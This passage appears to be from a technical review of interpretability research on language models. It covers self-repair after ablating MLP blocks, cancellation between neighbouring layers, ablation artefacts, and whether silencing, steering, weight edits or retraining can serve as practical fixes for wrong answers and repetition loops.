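Single MLP units account for another part of the compensation. Rushing and Nanda found units in the last MLP that normally counteract an earlier head's output and do so less when the head is missing. In Llama-7B, the most responsive of the last MLP's 11,008 units made up for at least 10 percent of one head's lost contribution in over 40 percent of the cases they examined. But the units changed from prompt to prompt. In the smaller Pythia-160M, no unit was among the ten most responsive on more than 16 percent of the tokens. Silencing the same small set of units along with the original block would therefore probably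 not block the compensation on every prompt.

### Neighbouring layers that cancel each other

Compensation may begin in the next layer. At NeurIPS 2025, Patrawala and colleagues reported that neighbouring layers cancel each other in ordinary use, with nothing removed. They compared what each layer writes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. Over about 100,000 tokens, the average for neighbouring layers was around −0.2, and for some pairs as low as −0.4. Layers further apart were mostly unrelated or pointed in similar directions.

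The pattern appears in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 models but not in GPT-2 or Phi. It is strongest in the first two thirds of the network, which includes several of the blocks that Li and colleagues silenced. MLPs seem to do most of the cancelling, since their outputs oppose those of both the previous MLP and the attention block just before them.

To test whether one layer really responds to the other, Patrawala and colleagues changed how much of a layer's contribution the next layer received:

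input to the next layer = earlier stream + (1 + α) × the layer's contribution

At α = 0 the model runs normally, at α = 1 the contribution doubles, and at α = −1 it is removed. The next layer's opposition to the contribution increased nearly linearly with α. At α = −1, the next layer often wrote something in the same direction as the removed contribution, especially in early layers. A layer after a silenced block might likewise restore part of what the block would have written.

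The cancelling is selective. For the strongest directions in a layer's output, the next layer tended either to remove the content completely or to reinforce it by about half. So whether a neighbouring block undoes an intervention may depend on what the silenced block had written as well as how much.

If an MLP normally removes unsuitable candidates that the previous layer wrote, silencing it also leaves them in the residual stream. One of them may then replace the wrong answer that the MLP supported, which would look like the redirected errors in the counting study. Nobody seems to have tested this on wrong answers.

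Self-repair is at least partly separate from this cancelling between neighbouring layers. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in GPT-2, where neighbouring layers do not systematically oppose each other. The cancelling also probably doesn't explain Phi-4's persistent sign errors, since it was absent in the Phi models.

### Activations that training never produced

Zeroing can give later layers input unlike anything they received in training, so their response may be a poor guide to how they normally work. One cause is the normalisation before each later block. Suppose a block's output has length 6 and is at right angles to the rest of the stream, which has length 8. Zeroing the block then shortens the whole stream from 10 to 8. Because the next block rescales its input to a standard size, it receives everything that remains 25 percent stronger than before. Unlike the final rescaling, this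 can change the answer, because attention and MLP blocks do not respond in proportion to their input.

Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one head in Pythia-160M with different values, on the tokens where the head contributed most to the right answer. The residual stream's norm fell on every token when the replacement was zeros, on 99 percent when it was the head's mean output, and on 91 percent when it was the head's output on other text. Zeroing another head could raise the right token's logit even though that head had been supporting the token. Only the final normalisation comes after that head, so no later layer could have caused the rise. Someone who looked only at the right token's logit might have concluded that the head suppressed the token, but comparing that logit with a rival token's would have avoided the mistake.

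They now suspect that many cases of self-repair may be side effects of this kind, though they first assumed that the models were repairing themselves on purpose. They recommend avoiding zeros, holding the normalisation factor at its original value, or using path patching, which changes a component's output only along chosen routes through the network. Patrawala and colleagues similarly warn that, in their own result at α = −1, the next layer's apparent help may be a reaction to a stream it would never normally receive.

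The answer 16 from Llama-3.2-1B might be an example. The intact model answered 8 for all six list lengths in that test, and Venkatesh silenced the MLP block at layer 14 only by zeroing its output. If replacing the output with its mean also gave 16, a stored second guess would be more plausible, while a different number would make it more likely that 16 was an accident of zeroing.

The problem affects successful repairs too, since a disturbed network can also produce the right answer by accident. The low breakage rates in Li and colleagues' six cases make an accidental repair less likely there, but they do not show what the block does when it is not silenced.

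### Choosing the next test

To tell these causes apart, the experimenter needs the complete answer, the logit margin and the block's direct contribution for every question, before and after silencing. Causes can occur together, so more than one row of the table can apply.

| What the experimenter observes | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives a different wrong answer | Another component supplies it | Find where the new answer takes the lead, and silence that block as well |
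| The margin improves by about as much as the block had taken away, but the answer stays wrong | Several blocks add to the error | Silence the largest contributors together, and compare with random groups of the same size |
| The block pushes strongly towards the wrong answer, but silencing it hardly moves the margin | Later layers compensate | Measure which later blocks changed their contribution, and hold those at their original outputs |
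| The result depends on the replacement value, or many healthy answers break | Unfamiliar activations | Try mean and resampled outputs, and reduce the block's output in steps |
| Chosen groups of blocks do no better than random ones | The search picked the wrong blocks, or the error is very widely spread | Copy in activations from a prompt that the model answers correctly, starting with the early layers |

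## Turning a located block into a usable fix

Silencing one MLP block repaired most of the failure set in each of Li and colleagues' six cases, but they needed the answer key to decide which questions belonged in those sets. People deploying a model don't have an answer key, so they must either silence the block on every question and accept some damage to right answers, or use another signal to decide when to silence it.

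### The break-even sum

Suppose a task contains F questions of the kind in the failure set and H questions that the model answers correctly. With repair rate r and breakage rate b, silencing the block on every question gains rF answers and loses bH. It therefore helps only if

H / F < r / b

For Gemma 4 12B on LogiQA, r / b is 85.9 / 12.0, so silencing helps only when there are fewer than about 7 healthy questions per failure. For the 31B model, r / b is 90.0 / 4.2, which raises that limit to about 21.

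Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, fails on 100 in this way, and gets the other 200 wrong in some other way. Silencing the block on every question would repair 86 answers and break 84 in the 12B model, and repair 90 and break about 29 in the 31B model. On an easier set with 850 right answers and 50 such failures, the 12B model would end up with 59 fewer correct answers overall and the 31B model with 9 more. The better a model already is at a task, the lower the breakage rate has to be for silencing to improve its overall score.

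These ratios are uncertain because the healthy panels were small. The 95 percent interval for the 12B model's breakage rate is about 8 to 18 percent, so the break-even point could be anywhere from 5 to 11 healthy questions per failure. The list-counting intervention repaired 84 answers and broke 182, so its net effect is already negative.

The sum leaves out the 200 other wrong answers. If silencing switched 12 percent of them to a random other option, about 8 would become right, so including them would change the sum little. The effect on other tasks could matter more, since a block silenced to fix LogiQA answers is also silent when the model translates or writes code. Silencing is also risky for long outputs. If it caused a serious mistake at one token in a thousand, 39 percent of 500-token answers would contain at least one.

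### Silencing the block only when needed

A detector could improve the sum by triggering the intervention on some questions and leaving the rest alone. If it fires on a share t of the failures and a share f of the healthy questions, the condition becomes

H / F < (t / f) × (r / b)

A detector that caught half the failures and fired on 5 percent of healthy questions would raise the limit for Gemma 4 12B from 7 to about 72. This estimate assumes the healthy questions it fires on are no more likely to break than the others, but they may well be, because a healthy question with a small logit margin probably looks more like a failure and is also easier to break.

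For multiple-choice questions, an obvious trigger is a mismatch between the written answer and the option the model ranks as most likely. This would signal a possible failure without the answer key, which is needed only to tell which of the two is right. But a system that has already ranked the options could simply output the top one. This would correct every question in the failure set without silencing anything, but it would also introduce an error wherever the written answer was right and the ranking wrong. Silencing would have to do better than this to be worth using. Li and colleagues do not report such a comparison in their main text, or any other trigger for MLP silencing that works without the answer key.

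### Layer routing with and without the answer key

They did test answer-blind selection for another intervention, layer routing, which changes which layers run without changing the weights. Some researchers search for a good route for each question, for example with a tree search or a genetic algorithm. Li and colleagues compared such searches with randomly chosen routes, giving both the same number of tries and the same scoring rule. They counted a question as solved if any of the routes produced the right answer, which can be checked only with the answer key. Random routes matched or beat structured search in all 43 combinations of model and task that remained after excluding three in which the output format had collapsed.

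Part of this success is luck, as in repeated sampling. With 200 random routes, Llama-3.2-3B reached 100 percent on ARC-Challenge, where most questions have only four options.

The gains nearly disappeared without the answer key. On ARC-Challenge, picking the best of 200 random routes with the key raised accuracy by 33.7 points, while a vote among 16 random routes lowered it by 2.0. A learned router, which chooses the route from the question, gained 0.1. Li and colleagues also tried six answer-blind ways of choosing among 32 routes and measured

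recovery = (selected accuracy − default accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − default accuracy)

The median recovery was negative for five of the six methods and 2.2 percent for the best one. If the default accuracy were 60 percent and the best possible accuracy 90 percent, a recovery of 2.2 percent would add less than one percentage point to accuracy.

Choosing a different MLP block to silence for each question would run into the same problem. Han and colleagues found that silencing at least one block repaired 77 percent of Llama-3-8B's failures, but this allows 32 tries per question, and someone still has to pick the right output. Silencing one fixed block is easier, because the only decision is whether to intervene. The routing results are a reason to be cautious about triggers that don't use the correct answer, but they don't show that a trigger for a fixed block would fail.

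### A detector that never fired

In *Located but Not Releasable*, Xun (2026) tested a complete fix, including a detector, on a very small transformer with 25.7 million parameters. The model reads observations from an invented causal system and predicts how one variable would respond if someone set another to a given value. In confounded systems, a third factor distorts the correlation between the two variables, sometimes giving it the opposite sign to the causal effect. On new confounded systems, the model bases its prediction on the correlation, even though a linear probe can read the causal structure from its residual stream.

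Xun archived the pass criteria before collecting the data they applied to. The search for a location succeeded. Xun took activations from a matching run without the suppression and copied them in at the evidence tokens of middle layers. Across the 48 of 608 systems that met the selection rules, this produced on average 89 percent of the change in behaviour that blanking out the evidence produces. A deployed model would not have the matching run, so Xun trained a detector to trigger the intervention and prepared a fixed vector to add to the stream whenever the detector fired.

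During calibration, the detector never fired on ordinary validation systems and fired on half of those that needed the intervention. On new data, it fired on none of the 2,400 outputs that needed the intervention and on about 7 percent of the ordinary ones, above the 2 percent limit. Because the detector missed every output that needed the intervention (t = 0), the fix cannot produce any gain, whatever its repair rate. The calibration set was probably too small to reveal this problem. Only 9 of its 40 systems were positive examples, so a validation group of eight would contain about two.

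Xun first recorded that the intervention had disturbed the model without helping it, but then found from the logs that the intervention had never run on the systems in question. Performance on ordinary systems had barely changed, so those results did not reveal the problem. Anyone testing a triggered fix should report how often it fires on the cases it is meant for.

Xun next removed the detector and intervened on every prompt. The test fits a line to the model's answers,

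predicted effect = a × true effect + b

where a perfect model has a = 1 and b = 0. The offset b fell from 0.38 to 0.31 at half strength and 0.26 at full strength, well short of the required 0.08. The slope a also fell, from 0.82 to 0.57, so the model responded less to the true effect as well. Computing a separate vector for each prompt made almost no difference. Xun concludes that no linear direction at this site would be enough, but this goes beyond the evidence, since b was still falling at the highest of only two strengths.

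### Using a supplied document in place of the answer key

When a model answers from a document in its prompt, the document can help decide which blocks to change. Ma, Zhang and Nie (2026), in *CoRect*, do this for questions on which the document contradicts what the model learned in training. In 282 of 500 such cases, the right answer ranked first at some layer but was not the final output. Their method repeats the following steps for each token the model writes:

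1. Run the model with the full prompt, and again with only the instructions.
2. Use the logit lens on the last few layers to find the tokens whose probability the full prompt raises most.
3. Choose one of these as the target, favouring tokens in the document that receive attention in the last layer.
4. Find every MLP block whose output lowers the target's logit, and remove that part of the output.

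For an MLP output u and the target's row w in the output matrix, step 4 applies whenever u · w is negative:

u_new = u − α × (u · w / |w|²) × w

Setting α to 1 removes the block's push against the target and leaves the rest of its output unchanged. A larger α makes the block push towards the target.

Average accuracy over six question-answering benchmarks rose from 66.9 to 73.0 percent in Qwen2.5-7B and from 63.1 to 68.5 percent in Llama-3-8B. It is less clear whether locating the blocks caused these gains. On NQ-Swap, a benchmark built around such conflicts, the method raised Llama's accuracy from 60.7 to 79.3 percent, but a simpler method that only contrasts the model's outputs with and without the document reached 80.1 percent. The simpler method did worse on average over the six benchmarks, at 66.6 percent.

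Ma and colleagues also report that their rule selects over 70 percent of the layers that causal tracing, which uses the right answer, identifies as critical. But if the sign of u · w were random, the rule would select about half of all layers, including about half of the critical ones.

If a search system retrieves a document containing a false statement, the method will push the model towards that statement. The method would also be hard to apply to PIQA questions, which come with no document, or to LogiQA, where the answer has to be inferred from the passage. It is slower than ordinary generation because the model has to run at least twice for each token.

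### Steering sign errors

Steering adds or subtracts a chosen direction in the residual stream, and sign errors in mathematics are a good test of it. The earlier success rates of 4 to 93 percent cover only wrong minus signs in the held-out solutions. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* also applied the same subtraction to correct minus signs. The table pools both batches of data, and its last column gives the ratio of correct to wrong minus signs at which gains and losses would balance.

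| Model | Task | Wrong minus signs changed | Correct minus signs broken | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Determinant | 39% | 59% | 0.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Integration | 54% | 37% | 1.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Determinant | 34% | 63% | 0.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Integration | 76% | 75% | 1.0 |
| Phi-4-14B | Determinant | 3% | 1% | 3 |
| Phi-4-14B | Integration | 4% | 0% | – |
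| Llama-3.3-70B | Determinant | 35% | 95% | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Integration | 81% | 100% | 0.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Determinant | 28% | 42% | 0.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Integration | 37% | 0% | – |

Some of the changes in the third column were also harmful. On determinants, 9 of Llama's 42 changes turned a right sign into a wrong one.

Correct signs far outnumber wrong ones. Gemma produced only 218 usable sign errors from a bank of 4,050 determinant problems, so steering it on every problem would do far more harm than good. The direction represents "minus" and does not distinguish a wrong minus from a right one. Copying activations from correct solutions into faulty ones at the same layers also repaired almost nothing, which suggests that these layers contain little information about whether the sign is wrong.

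Steering looks like a usable fix only for Qwen on integration, where it changed 13 of 35 wrong minus signs and broke no correct ones. But there were no correct plus signs on which to test for damage.

The paper suggests that a model is easier to steer if its late layers always push towards a minus, as in Qwen, than if they strengthen whichever sign is ahead, as in Llama. The table gives only mixed support for this, because steering changed more of Llama's errors than Qwen's on both tasks.

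### Editing weights

A permanent weight change needs no trigger, but it applies to every input, so it has to pass the break-even test. It also requires choosing which layer to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, gets right. They located each fact with causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a sentence, restores the clean activations at a few layers, and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. They then replaced each fact with a false one using ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing one MLP weight matrix.

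The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8 percent. At layer 6, the usual place for such edits in GPT-J, stronger tracing effects went with slightly worse edits. But ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain among the other layers. Inserting a false fact is also a different problem from letting a model give an answer it already favours. When Hase and colleagues changed the task to recovering the right answer from a noisy prompt, tracing did predict success to some extent, although always editing an early or middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

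Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, found a permanent change that is closer to silencing. One can write a weight matrix as a sum of components ordered by size,

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

and keep only the first few. Doing this to selected matrices, sometimes with almost all the components removed, improved accuracy on question answering. Keeping none of the components of an MLP's output matrix would silence the block completely, apart from any constant term. The removed components often encoded common words or wrong answers of the right type, such as another city when the answer is a city. The largest gains came on information that was rare in the training data.

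The follow-up study *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) also found that reducing the rank of MLP matrices in deeper layers helps models reason from the prompt. When this corrected an answer, the full model had often predicted a generic word that commonly follows the preceding one, which fits the idea that some MLP blocks add a learned default. If rank reduction raises accuracy on a benchmark, it also passes the break-even test there. But Sharma and colleagues searched for the best settings separately for each model and dataset, so a setting that helps on one task may not help on another.

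*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* edits far fewer weights. Gemma 4 models sometimes fall into repetition loops when writing long lists. Asked for the 88 constellations, the smallest model gave mostly correct entries up to number 47 and then wrote "Volans" 41 times. The researchers zeroed the attention and MLP output of each layer in turn to see which layers most affected the repeated token. They then ranked individual MLP units and tested the candidates on full outputs.

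In the smallest model, E2B, layers 13 to 15 had the strongest effect, but the best edits were at layers 10 and 12. Perhaps the later layers write the repeated word while the earlier ones determine whether the loop begins. The mismatch between the strongest layers and the best edits supports Hase and colleagues' warning in a different kind of failure.

Reversing the output of a single unit in E2B removed all 13 loops from the 128 outputs used to select the edit. On 96 new outputs, it removed 5 loops but introduced 3, so the total fell only from 6 to 4. The number of outputs that ended normally fell from 90 to 81. The next table shows the results of the final edits on new outputs.

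| Model | Edit | Loops before | Loops after |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | Two units | 6 of 96 | 1 of 96 |
| E4B | Three units | 18 of 96 | 2 of 96 |
| 26B | Three experts | 9 of 96 | 6 of 96 |
| 31B | 1,062 units | 13 of 96 | 3 of 96 |

The evidence is strongest for E4B, where the selected edit did better than all five random ones whether or not the model reasoned before answering. In the 26B model, masking randomly chosen experts (the parallel MLPs in a mixture-of-experts layer) did about as well as the selected edit. All the loops occurred on four rewordings of prompts used to select the edits, so the results may not extend to other lists.

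Reducing loops did not always improve the answers. E2B's lists covered 80 percent of the required items before the edit and 70 percent after it. With longer output limits, the edited 26B and 31B models often stopped repeating themselves word for word but kept correcting the same uncertain fact without reaching an answer.

Repetition is easier to act on than wrong answers to multiple-choice questions because software can detect a loop without an answer key. A system could leave the weights unchanged until a loop begins, then apply the edit. The researchers suggest this as future work.

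### Retraining

The same study compares its edits with a training method that teaches a model to prefer a different token at the point where a loop begins. In Qwen3.5-4B, 181 of 400 outputs originally contained repetition. Editing 100 units reduced this to 104, and training on a pool of 20,000 generated examples reduced it to zero. However, 113 of those 181 outputs still ran to the length limit after training. Of all 400 outputs, 95 ended normally originally, 166 with the edit and 189 with training.

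Training also required suitable examples and stopping at the right time. A version trained for longer did much worse on six of seven benchmarks. On Gemma 4 E4B, where the same procedure yielded only 2,080 examples, training left the number of loops at 18 of 96, while the three-unit edit reduced it to 2.

Li and colleagues examined training on a larger scale, comparing base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. This method uses the answer key during training, so the finished model needs neither a key nor a trigger. In four comparisons on maths problems, the trained models correctly answered 11 to 68 of 300 questions that the base model had got wrong, but got 6 to 24 wrong that it had answered correctly. The base model had already produced every newly correct answer at least once in 200 samples. When its default answer was wrong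 but more than 35 percent of its samples were right, training corrected the default answer for 85 to 92 percent of questions.

This training does nearly what a fix for the failure set should do, since it makes the model write answers it could already produce. But part of the gain came from the prompt format. When the trained models used the base model's prompt, they kept only 41 to 50 percent of the newly correct answers. Training can also narrow the range of answers a model finds. In one 32-billion-parameter model, default accuracy rose from 55.0 to 69.7 percent, but the share of questions it could solve at least once in 200 samples fell from 96.0 to 82.7 percent. Li and colleagues do not report whether training fixes wrong answers to questions that a model recognizes correctly, so we can't directly compare training with silencing an MLP block.
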